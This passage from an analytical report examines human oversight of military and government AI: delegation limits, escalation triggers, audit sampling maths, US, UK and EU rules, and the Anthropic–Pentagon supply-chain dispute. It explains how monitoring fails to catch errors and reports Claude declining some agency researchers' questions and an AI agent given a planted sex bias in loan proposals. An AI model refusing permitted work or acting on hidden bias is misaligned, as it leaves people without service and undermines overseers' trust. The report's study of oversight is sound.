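The third part is a written delegation with an end date. It states what the software may decide, where and under what conditions. It lapses unless it is renewed, whereas an open-ended delegation would continue even if the commander stopped paying attention. If it lasts 72 hours, she has to approve it again every three days. She is in the loop when she approves a renewal, and over the loop when she supervises the 3,000 assignments it covers without approving each one.

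The fourth part is a set of rules for passing cases to people. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of systems built around language models, describes "escalation triggers", which let a system run alone until it encounters sensitive data, an irreversible operation or a case where its confidence falls below a threshold. Designers can list many irreversible operations in advance, but low confidence is a weaker trigger because a model that is confidently wrong will not set it off.

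Officers must also be available to take the cases the software hands over. If it handles 1,000 assignments a day and hands over 2% of them, officers receive 20. If a sandstorm raises the share to 30%, they receive 300 and may start approving them unread. The handover must come before the software acts. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) calls a request that arrives after an irreversible act "notification rather than control".

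For the fifth part, people monitor the results by checking a sample of assignments, comparing totals and following up complaints.

Sixth, someone has the power to narrow, suspend or end the delegation. To be able to use that power, they need a fallback that staff have practised. If the headquarters has moved all its flight planners to other jobs, suspending the software will ground the drones, and a commander who knows that will put off suspending it.

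Finally, a named person answers for the arrangement. That person should be able to change the other six parts, which a sergeant who checks samples usually can't. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a lender's reviewer who approves 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day. They call this reviewer a "moral crumple zone", the anthropologist Madeleine Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for a failure without having had the power or information to prevent it. In their view, the organisation that delegated the task remains responsible for what the agent does. They offer this as a proposition, since no court has yet divided responsibility between such an organisation and its reviewer.

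### Four tests

A system can run for months with a committee nominally in charge of it, and from the outside it is hard to tell whether anyone is over the loop or everyone is out of it. Four questions separate the two cases:

1. Has someone stated the limits?
2. Can people see the results?
3. Can they withdraw the system's authority in time?
4. Does someone answer for it?

If the answer to any of them is no, people supervise the system in name only.

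The first and last questions are mostly about paperwork, though the paperwork has to match what people do. Answering the second requires evidence of outcomes, which activity counts don't provide. A log of 1,000 completed flights doesn't show whether the drones looked in the right places. A targeting campaign that records every launch but loses the staff who investigate civilian deaths would also fail on the second question.

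The third question depends on how quickly harm builds up. People have to notice a fault, decide what to do and switch the system off before the harm becomes unacceptable. If the headquarters takes six days to notice that 1% of flights go to the wrong place and another day to act, it will have wasted about 70 flights. It can probably tolerate that, but if the software launched missiles instead, the same delay would result in about 70 wrong strikes.

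Oktenli takes the stricter view that any action a system completes before a human can intervene was, in practice, taken without authority. That seems too strong for a system with a proper delegation, because a commander can authorise a kind of action in advance, just as she can order a gun crew to return fire without asking her first. His argument is stronger when the system meets a situation the commander didn't foresee, because the action may then satisfy the wording of the delegation even though she would have forbidden it.

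### Human-in-command, society-in-the-loop and ordinary delegation

The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published its Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI in 2019. Human agency and oversight is the first of the guidelines' seven requirements, which the group's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) repeats. According to the University of Edinburgh's *EU Guidelines for AI Systems*, the guidelines allow for three approaches to oversight: human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and "human-in-command". The expert group defines human-in-command as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its wider effects on society, and to decide whether, when and how to use it.

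Human-in-command therefore overlaps with supervision over the loop but covers more. A defence minister in command of a targeting system could require an officer to approve every strike, which would put the officer in the loop. She could instead authorise the software to act within limits, with herself or her officers over the loop. Being in command means having the power to choose between these arrangements. It doesn't by itself require an end date or any particular amount of checking.

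"Society-in-the-loop" (SITL) concerns where a system's goals come from. *Society-in-the-Loop* (Rahwan, 2017) reserves "human-in-the-loop" (HITL) for systems whose goals nobody disputes, such as landing an aircraft safely. When a system affects many groups with competing interests, Rahwan argues, society must decide which values to trade off against each other and who receives the benefits or bears the burdens. One of his examples is how much collateral damage, if any, is acceptable in autonomous warfare. He summarizes the idea as "SITL = HITL + Social Contract".

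A headquarters can pass all four tests without having done any of this. It might permit ten civilian deaths for each senior commander killed, state that limit clearly, check it carefully and assign a general to answer for it. Supervision over the loop would then keep the software within a policy the public had never accepted.

Ordinary delegation looks very similar to keeping a human over the loop, since superiors have long set aims and limits for people they can't watch. Armies call one version mission command, in which a commander explains the purpose of an operation and leaves subordinates to work out how to achieve it. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* traces mission command to the Prussian reforms of the 19th century.

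The main difference is that mission command relies on subordinates to understand what the commander wants. A lieutenant with orders to hold a bridge may leave it when he learns that the enemy has crossed elsewhere, because he knows why the bridge mattered. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict* says that AI systems "cannot yet accurately interpret intent". Language models follow loosely worded orders much better than older software did, so this gap may be narrowing. Until it closes, anyone delegating to software has to spell out much that a commander could leave unsaid to a lieutenant.

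A program running in a hundred units can also make the same mistake in all of them at once, whereas a hundred lieutenants will misread an order in different ways, and some will ask what it means. But engineers can correct every copy of the program within hours, which is faster than anyone can correct a hundred lieutenants.

### Air defence within preset parameters

A ship's air defence system in automatic mode is the clearest military case of authority given in advance. The parameters the crew sets beforehand might cover an object's speed, height and direction.

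Whether the crew are on the loop or over it depends on how much time they have. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar at 15 kilometres arrives in 50 seconds, so a crew member who needs 20 seconds to assess it can still stop a mistaken launch. If six objects arrive together from different directions, the crew have only about eight seconds for each, and their veto has little practical effect. They have then moved from on the loop to over it without changing any settings, and their control rests on the parameters they chose earlier.

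The arrangement does well on three of the tests. The limits are explicit, the captain can turn off the automatic mode before the next engagement, and the captain answers for the ship. The question about results is harder because a ship may go years without a real attack. Its crew can't learn the error rate from experience and must rely on trials and simulated raids, which cover only the situations that somebody thought to include.

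An object can also meet the parameters and still be the wrong target. Patriot classified the British Tornado as a missile in 2003 because of its flight path and speed, so a limit based on those two measurements would not have prevented the mistake. A limit based on place and time, such as one that blocks automatic fire along the return route of friendly aircraft, might have saved it.

Air defence also complicates the advice about end dates. Oktenli wants systems to hold and then abort when authorisation for a high-stakes action is missing, which is sensible for a strike on a building. But a ship under missile attack may not survive if its system stops because the delegation has expired. The delegation should lapse when the ship leaves the dangerous area, and control should then return to a crew that is ready to take it.

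### Synthesized Command and Control

In 2026, Annett and Giordano proposed "Synthesized Command and Control", or SYNTHComm, in Breaking Defense's *Synthesized Command & Control*. It would extend preset authority from a single weapon to military AI in general. As in *Losing the Loop*, they argue that algorithms shape a decision before anyone approves it. But if people had to approve every step, the military would lose the speed that makes AI attractive, so they propose building the commander's preferences into the software beforehand.

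Annett and Giordano picture a system's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. Slowly changing elements, such as the commander's intent and policy constraints, are the low frequencies, and quick reactions to local events are the high ones. A weighting function, like an audio equaliser, preserves the low frequencies and turns the high ones up or down according to the mission's priorities, the acceptable risk and the conditions. They also want to use fuzzy logic, a branch of mathematics that allows degrees between true and false, so that authority can shift gradually between human and machine.

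Annett and Giordano's proposal is close to supervision over the loop, although they don't use the term. It sets aims through weightings and limits through constraints, and they mention validation and "transition conditions". But the article gives no end date for the authority it would build in, and it doesn't explain how a commander would withdraw it during an operation. Annett and Giordano extend responsibility from individual decisions to the architecture that produces them but don't name who would answer for it, so a commander, a software company and a procurement office could each blame the others.

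Turning intent into numbers is also harder than the analogy suggests. Suppose a commander wants to destroy launchers and keep a bridge intact for her own advance. Her staff give each launcher a value of 10 and the bridge a value of 6. When a launcher parks on the bridge, a strike that destroys both would score 10 − 6 = 4, so the software recommends it. The weights reflect that she cares about both, but she may never have been willing to trade one for the other. If the bridge must survive, protecting it should be an operating limit, which the software cannot trade away for any number of launchers.

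The proposal is an opinion article without test results, and its notation is inconsistent. The text and the diagram's caption use the same symbol for different things, the first for the behaviour that results from the weighting and the second for supervisory constraints. SYNTHComm has also meant somewhat different things. In February, *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power* (Annett, 2026) described it as a way to move people between positions in, on and near the loop as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. That version keeps a place for human approval during an operation, whereas the Breaking Defense article relies mainly on design and configuration beforehand.

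### A ministry and its caseworkers

Civil ministries often combine two positions. In *Challenging the Human-in-the-loop in Algorithmic Decision-making*, Tschiatschek, Stamboliev and colleagues (2024) distinguish the "strategic decision-maker", who chooses an algorithm and its goals, from the "practical decision-maker", the official who applies it to individuals. In their example, an employment service's algorithm uses details such as age, gender and care duties to predict a person's chances of finding work and recommends whether to fund a training course. A caseworker makes the final decision.

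The caseworkers are in the loop because no job seeker gets a course without them. The ministry is over the loop because it picks the algorithm and sets its goals but never meets the job seekers. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) defines human oversight as the active involvement of at least one operator who monitors the system, evaluates its decisions and can intervene. The caseworkers could meet that definition, but a minister who reads quarterly totals probably couldn't meet it alone.

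Tschiatschek and colleagues model the ministry as scoring each algorithm and picking the one with the best score. The score adds the ministry's main objective, such as employment, to a weighted sum of social measures, such as the difference in unemployment between women and men. But the score that society ends up with depends on the final decisions, which caseworkers can change. If they may change anything, the ministry has no control over the values that its policy realises.

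Rules that restrict the caseworkers' changes only partly help, because the ministry can still pick the wrong algorithm if it ignores how caseworkers will use it. Suppose that algorithm A scores 10 if caseworkers follow it, but 4 if they depart from it as far as the rules allow. Algorithm B scores 8 and 7 in the same two cases. A is better if caseworkers follow it, but a cautious ministry that doesn't know how they will behave should choose B, since its worst case is better. Tschiatschek and colleagues propose this worst-case rule as one way to choose.

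They also ran experiments that replaced the caseworkers with other classifiers or random corrections, and the job seekers with 506 records from a Boston housing dataset. In one, they gave the strategic decision-maker fixed weights for two social values and found a wide range of other weights that would change no more than 1% of the decisions. They conclude that an official who alters one case in a hundred can obscure the values that the ministry intended. But 1% of 506 is about five cases, so the result could also mean that large changes in the weights sometimes changed very few decisions in this dataset.

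Another experiment tested what happens when local officials correct decisions to match past outcomes. Accuracy rose from 0.45 to 0.55, while the penalty for decisions linked to an area's racial make-up rose from 6.65 to 7.99 (standard error nearly 0.6 for each). These changes fit the argument, but the evidence is weak. The researchers had split the houses at the median price, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.5, close to both results.

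The theoretical point doesn't depend on these results. A ministry that audits only its algorithm misses the caseworkers' decisions, which also affect what happens to job seekers. It needs to record the final decisions and the reason for each departure from the algorithm's recommendation. Some departures will reflect prejudice, but others will be sensible, since a caseworker may learn in conversation that a father has just lost his childcare. Tschiatschek and colleagues recommend carefully reviewing the reasons when an official often departs from the algorithm, and they suggest sharing statistics with each official on what colleagues elsewhere are deciding.

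### How many cases supervisors must check

Monitoring only a sample saves a lot of work. If each check takes ten minutes, checking all 1,000 of the headquarters' daily drone assignments would take 167 hours. Checking 50 would take 8 hours and 20 minutes, which one officer can do in a shift. But errors take longer to find with sampling, and that delay is easy to calculate.

Suppose that 1% of the assignments are wrong and the officer picks cases at random. Each case has a 0.99 chance of being correct, so the chance of finding no error in n cases is 0.99^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error, she needs that figure to fall below 0.05. It does so at 299 cases:

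0.99^299 = 0.0495.

At 50 cases a day, she needs six days. The software makes 6,000 assignments in that time, and about 60 of them are wrong.

This assumes that she recognises every error she looks at. If she recognises only half, she detects errors in only 0.5% of the cases she checks, and she needs 598 cases. Both the delay and the number of errors double.

| Cases checked per day, out of 1,000 | Share of errors recognised | Checks needed | Days needed | Errors by then |
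|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | All | 299 | 6 | 60 |
| 50 | Half | 598 | 12 | 120 |
| 100 | All | 299 | 3 | 30 |
| 500 | All | 299 | 0.6 | 6 |

In the last column, the number of errors that occur before supervisors have a 95% chance of seeing one is roughly 3 divided by the share of cases they check, and divided again by the share of errors they recognise. This number doesn't depend on the error rate, so better software makes errors rarer but doesn't reduce how many happen before a random sample is likely to reveal one. If a system errs once in 10,000 decisions, supervisors would need almost 30,000 checks, or about 600 days at 50 a day, and by then the system would again have made about 60 errors. If a single error could kill the commander who is secretly exploring a ceasefire, sampling will very probably find the problem too late.

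A single error is also not enough to tell whether the error rate has changed. Suppose the headquarters accepts a 1% error rate and wants to know if the rate has doubled. In 300 checks, the officer expects three errors at the old rate and six at the new one. If she raises the alarm at six or more, she has about an 8% chance of a false alarm when the rate hasn't changed, and about a 44% chance of missing a doubling. She can reduce both risks at once only by checking more cases, which means waiting longer or finding more officers.

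Some faults, however, show up only when people look at many cases together. PDPC gives the example of a stock-recommendation algorithm that causes herding when enough investors follow it, even if each recommendation looks reasonable. Darapaneni and colleagues built an artificial log of 6,000 loan accounts in which an AI agent guessed each holder's sex and let the guess influence its proposals. The agent proposed freezing accounts or similar action for 36.9% of the accounts it took to be women's and 31.2% of those it took to be men's. Because the two groups might have differed in risk, the researchers also compared accounts at the same level of risk and found an average gap of 6 percentage points. A reviewer who approved the proposals one at a time could not have seen that gap. The researchers planted the bias themselves, so the test shows that such an audit can work, but not how common such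 bias is in real agents.

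## What laws and military rules require of human judgment

Few rules on military AI require a person to approve each use of force, the main exception being nuclear launch. Most set a standard for human involvement and let armed forces choose whether a person is in, on or over the loop.

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already applies to autonomous weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the parties to a conflict must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm, and take feasible precautions to protect civilians. These duties don't specify what role a human must play in the loop. A captain whose ship automatically shoots down incoming missiles usually acts lawfully, while a commander who personally fires at a school she knows is full of children breaks the law.

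### Appropriate levels of human judgment

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. Its central standard is that a weapon's design must allow commanders and operators to apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. Human Rights Watch (2023) considers the directive inadequate and says the revision did not change it radically.

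The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons doesn't require a human in the loop, though people often read it that way. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* notes that the 2012 version never uses the phrase and doesn't ban autonomous weapons. The 2023 version takes the same approach, defining autonomous weapons as a category and setting out how the Pentagon may approve them. A rule requiring a person to approve every engagement would have banned the whole category.

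The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. In a 2018 paper for the UN talks on autonomous weapons, the US government explained that the right level of judgment depends on the weapon and the kind of warfare, and can differ between functions of the same weapon. The Congressional Research Service, which advises American lawmakers, reads the standard as covering how, when, where and why people use a weapon, not as requiring manual control.

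Suppose an officer at the invented headquarters wants to release a drone that will search 100 square kilometres of desert for two hours and attack any missile launcher it recognises. She chooses the area, the time and the type of target, and those choices can count as appropriate judgment under the directive. She is in the loop for the release. If she watches a live feed with an abort button, she is also on the loop for each attack. If the drone flies beyond radio contact, she can only be over the loop. The directive permits all of these arrangements.

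The directive requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Weapons that defend ships and bases against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them, which covers the usual use of Patriot and Aegis. A weapon must also complete its engagements within a timeframe and area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must break off or request more human input. This is effectively an operating limit, so the directive contains part of what supervision over the loop needs.

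The word "allow" weakens the standard. A designer can satisfy it by giving an operator the opportunity to exercise judgment, even if the operator later has 200 alerts and no time to judge them. The directive separately requires operators of these weapons to use appropriate care, but the Pentagon decides what is appropriate, and outsiders see little of that process. DefenseScoop (2023) reported that the department was staying quiet about its reviews of lethal autonomous weapons nine months after the revision.

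The 2023 directive still appears to be in force. In June 2026 President Trump ordered an update by 3 September, but on 16 September Military Times still described the 2023 directive as the policy, and there is no public sign of a replacement. Its definitions are disputed, which matters because a weapon that falls outside them can escape the senior review. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) calls the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means a critical gap and argues for updating the definitions instead of starting again.

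### Meaningful human control

Campaigners want a stronger standard, "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 popularised in 2013. Broadly, it requires that people understand a system well enough, and have enough time and power to control it, for its actions to count as their own. Diplomats found the standard easy to support, partly because they didn't have to define "meaningful" precisely.

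The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more exact account in 2018. They started from theories of free will about when a person controls an action, even if earlier causes explain it. One influential answer is that she controls it if she acts through a process that responds to reasons and is her own. They adapted this answer to machines and arrived at two conditions.

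The tracking condition requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. If a fact would make the officer hold fire, the system should hold fire too. Suppose the desert drone finds a launcher with its crew standing beside it, hands up. The officer wouldn't attack, because the law protects people who surrender. If the drone can recognise launchers but can't recognise surrender, it attacks anyway and so fails to track her reasons.

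Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person involved in designing or using the system who understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. Knowing only that "the software finds launchers" isn't enough for an officer to meet this condition, but studying the trials and learning how the drone mistakes water tankers for launchers might be.

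Neither condition requires anyone to approve each attack, and a person who does approve each one can still fail both. If Abraham's sources are right, the officers who spent 20 seconds approving each of Lavender's targets failed both. Their decisions didn't depend on the most important fact, whether the man was a militant, and they didn't understand how the machine had reached its result.

Someone over the loop can meet both conditions, but only if the operating limits keep the system out of situations it can't recognise. The officer could restrict the drone to launchers without crews nearby, if it can detect people reliably, or she could keep a radio link and approve each attack. The conditions are easier to meet with a missile-defence system far out at sea, because few objects approaching at three times the speed of sound carry people.

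This makes meaningful human control harder to satisfy than the American standard. The directive requires a weapon to give people room for judgment. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the system's behaviour to actually follow from good judgment, including in cases that nobody watches. The added difficulty comes from that requirement, not from putting people in a different position. Theirs is a better standard, but it is hard to turn into a test. An inspector can check for an abort button in a minute. Checking whether a drone would respond to every morally relevant fact would take a list of those facts, and commanders, engineers and ministers may disagree about what belongs on it.

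Campaigners have therefore turned the idea into narrower demands. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or that people can't meaningfully control, and restrictions on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target humans. Both proposals would ban the desert drone if it targeted soldiers, but might allow it within strict limits if it targeted only launchers.

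### The revised American targeting doctrine

The US military's Joint Staff issues a common procedure for choosing targets. It approved a new version in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg obtained the document, which was unclassified but unreleased, and reported its contents in June in an article that NDTV republished. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes a move from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

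In this report's terms, that is a move from "in the loop" to "on the loop". Another passage goes further and suggests that the speed of future wars and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

The same document warns forces against relying too much on AI output without human oversight. It also recognises "serious moral and legal dilemmas" that call for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. An appendix on the history of automation in targeting adds that automation can't replace human thinking. Commanders stay responsible for priorities, effects and timing in their area, whatever tool they use.

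When Bloomberg asked about the document, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. This is consistent with the doctrine, because the official was describing present practice and the chapter is about the future. But the assurance covers only "critical" decisions, and the official didn't say which those are. They surely include strikes, but probably not ranking one launcher ahead of another.

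The chapter also doesn't authorise any particular weapon. A system that initiated attacks by itself would still need review under Directive 3000.09, so the update to that directive matters more than the doctrine's predictions.

### The June 2026 presidential memorandum

President Trump ordered the update on 5 June in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The memorandum gives the Pentagon 90 days to revise the directive and requires annual reviews after that. The new version must ensure that the military adopts AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum doesn't require the Pentagon to keep or drop the words "appropriate levels of human judgment". Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* suggests that the update could radically change the American approach.

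The memorandum requires AI systems to be controllable and defines "controllability" as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A person over the loop can meet this definition, since corrective action may come after the event and the definition doesn't require approval beforehand or a veto during the action.

The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year. Commanders and agency heads remain accountable for lawful use.

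Congress could write some of these standards into law. Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to keep lethal force under human authority (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*). The bill would also make some of the directive's testing rules law and require reports to Congress on incidents with autonomous weapons, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it doesn't spell out what human judgment would look like. The bill has not become law. Senate Democrats blocked their chamber's version in July in protest at the war with Iran, and it had made no progress by the time War on the Rocks published *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, after Congress had adjourned for the midterm elections.

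### Nuclear launch

The rules are stricter for nuclear weapons. In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use them, the first time the two countries' leaders had said so together. The statement isn't a treaty, provides for no inspections and doesn't define "control", but a system that launched by default while an officer watched would be very hard to reconcile with it.

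In the US defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. "Positive" means that a person must act to carry out the decision. If the officers in a missile silo do nothing, the missile does not launch, so they are in the loop by Baum and Laux's test. The act also protects the checks that confirm an order comes from the president.

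It is still a statement of policy with no penalty, and it deals mainly with what happens after the president has decided. A president who has ten minutes to respond to a warning depends on sensors, analysts and software to learn whether an attack is under way. A false warning could lead to a launch even if every human action was positive and every order was authentic.

The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review covered that earlier stage too, promising a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the administration restated the promise as a prohibition in a framework that accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The public text of NSPM-11 does not replace the prohibition,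 though the White House also ordered a classified annex, which might. Nothing suggests that the government plans to automate its warning of an attack. The statute on launch remains, but the public commitment to keep a human in the loop when informing the president seems to be gone.

### The Geneva talks and British policy

For more than ten years, governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its seventh review conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 with a mandate to develop an instrument on autonomous weapons over the next two years. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that a group of government experts will also recommend whether the instrument should be legally binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called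 the outcome a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. The UN secretary-general had wanted a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. The General Assembly can act by majority vote, and in October 163 states there supported a call to negotiate an instrument, but that vote can't oblige the states that are building the weapons.

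Britain's 2022 policy on defence AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This could be real-time human supervision, which is on the loop, or control through the system's operational parameters, which is over it. The British government also says it does not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons, meaning weapons that operate without such involvement. A British frigate can therefore use an automatic air-defence mode without breaching the policy. Britain's training card for project teams defines "in the loop" much more strictly, but the policy doesn't require every weapon to meet that definition.

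### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains the most detailed legal description of human oversight, but it doesn't apply to armed forces. Article 14 covers high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who receives public benefits. Once the duties on these systems take effect, providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Depending on the risk, an overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, notice failures, interpret its output, disregard or override it, and stop the system safely. Overseers must also stay aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to ensure that overseers have the necessary competence, training and authority.

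The act's requirements come close to the list of what a person in or on the loop needs. Unlike the Pentagon's directive, they cover systems that only advise, because the act classes some software as high-risk for influencing decisions about people's lives.

Article 14 requires human approval before action in only one case. When a system identifies a person remotely by face or other biometric data, nobody may act on the match until two competent people have separately confirmed it. Policing and border control are exempt where the double check is disproportionate under the law. In all other cases, an organisation may put people on the loop. It could perhaps put them over the loop for low-stakes functions, provided they could still override results and stop the system.

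Article 2 excludes systems that people use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever supplies them. Because the exclusion depends on how a system is used, the act could well apply if an army's personnel office bought a commercial system to screen civilian job applicants. The act, including its requirement for two human checks on a face match, would not apply if the same army used a system only to rank people as targets.

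| Standard | Must a person approve each decision? | Can people supervise only from over the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | No | Yes, usually after senior review |
| Meaningful human control, in the philosophers' version | No | Yes, if limits exclude what the system can't recognise |
| British policy of 2022 | No | Yes, through preset parameters |
| US statute on nuclear launch | Yes, when executing the order | No |
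| Biden–Xi statement | Probably, though "control" has no definition | Probably not |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 (civilian uses) | Only for some biometric matches | Perhaps, if people can still override and stop it |

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also try to set limits by contract. Anthropic, whose model Claude ran on the Pentagon's classified networks, wanted assurances that the military would not use it in fully autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology wasn't yet reliable enough for such weapons and that humans should make the final decision to use force. According to AP's *Trump Calls for Military to Accelerate Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the company had to allow every use the Pentagon deemed lawful.

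Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons after review, so "any lawful use" includes them. Anthropic was asking for a human in the loop where American rules don't require one.

On 3 March 2026 Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which would let the Pentagon bar its products from defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. In August a federal judge in California ruled for the company on one of the laws and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one.

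The rulings differed largely because the two laws are worded differently. The California case concerned a law about the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a system. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the law in the Washington case covers sabotage or manipulation by "any person", and the majority decided that it required no hostile intent. The dissenting judge disagreed. The majority also found that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order.

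The Pentagon argued that an AI model might refuse to cooperate during an operation and cause deaths. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) mentions two earlier episodes that supported this argument. Claude had declined to answer some questions from one agency's researchers, and Anthropic had said that its terms of use ruled out a possible military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory send updates.

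Both sides have a serious point. A commander needs to know that her tools will work, and voters can't remove a software company's board as they can a government. If suppliers wrote the limits, the rules of war could vary from one company's model to another's, and the Pentagon could avoid strict limits by switching suppliers. But the government's right to decide doesn't make a weapon reliable. Tests could support or refute Amodei's claim about reliability, and a company that knows how its model fails may be the first to see that a use is unsafe. Neither court had to decide whether Anthropic's limits were wise.

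In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favour in three major cases since 2018. For now, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts under one law, but an injunction blocks the designation under the other.

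### Advice that no weapons rule covers

Anthropic's limits concerned autonomous weapons and surveillance. They left out much of the military use of AI in which people formally make the decisions, such as American forces' use of Claude in operations against Iran. The weapons rules leave the same gap. Directive 3000.09 applies to weapon systems, the Geneva talks concern weapons that attack without further human action, and the nuclear statute covers the execution of an order. Software that proposes a target or drafts a minister's options usually falls outside all of them.

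Humanitarian law still applies to a strike that follows from such advice, and the commander must take feasible precautions. But the law sets no standard for the software, such as how many wrong proposals are too many or how long an officer needs to examine each one. At the September hearing in Congress, the military ethicist Joseph Chapa raised questions that apply to targeting lists as well as missiles. He urged policymakers to look beyond a system's degree of autonomy and ask whether it relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards.

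A 2021 Pentagon memo set out six tenets of responsible AI, which apply to advisory tools and include oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes an October report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. The GAO surveyed officials from ten AI projects, including tools for surveillance and tactical decisions. Four said their project's requirements weren't aligned with the tenets, and three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment. The office that helps teach the tenets had filled three of its ten posts.

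Ten officials can't represent more than 300 projects, and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. Most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets. A more general problem is the tenets' legal status. They come from a memo rather than a department instruction, as the GAO's Alissa Czyz pointed out, so a project leader who ignores them hasn't broken a binding rule.

Governments could write stronger rules for AI advice. Britain's 2024 directive on dependable AI covers AI across its armed forces, not only in weapons. NSPM-11 orders a policy on how agencies govern AI in national security systems, and that policy could set requirements for decision support. Such rules are harder to write than rules for weapons because lawmakers can require approval at the moment of attack, while advice influences a decision gradually and through many documents.

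International law limits when a state may impose a blockade, and the cabinet considering one must approve it before any ship sails. But if a language model has summarized 300 cables in two pages and left out the rival's private offer to talk, none of the weapons rules requires anyone to read the original cables before the vote.

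## How AI can improve strategic decisions

Because few rules cover AI advice, governments mostly choose for themselves how much of it to use. Supporters of using it for strategic decisions claim that AI can read more than a staff can, forecast events well, produce and test more options, raise objections to the plan that leaders favour, and free up time for deliberation. The evidence is best for forecasting, but most of it comes from questions that are much easier to score than a decision to impose a blockade.

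### Prediction and judgment

Prediction means filling in missing information from the available data, such as recognising a launcher in a photograph or estimating what a rival will do next month. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence in War*, use this distinction to argue that machine learning makes prediction easier and judgment more valuable. Someone must decide what, if anything, to do about each new prediction.

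The cabinet considering a blockade needs both. Suppose its advisers expect a blockade to stop the missile shipments with probability 0.8 and to cause a clash at sea with probability 0.3. For sanctions, the figures are 0.3 and 0.05. If a minister gives stopping the missiles a value of S and a clash a cost of C, she should prefer the blockade when this sum is positive:

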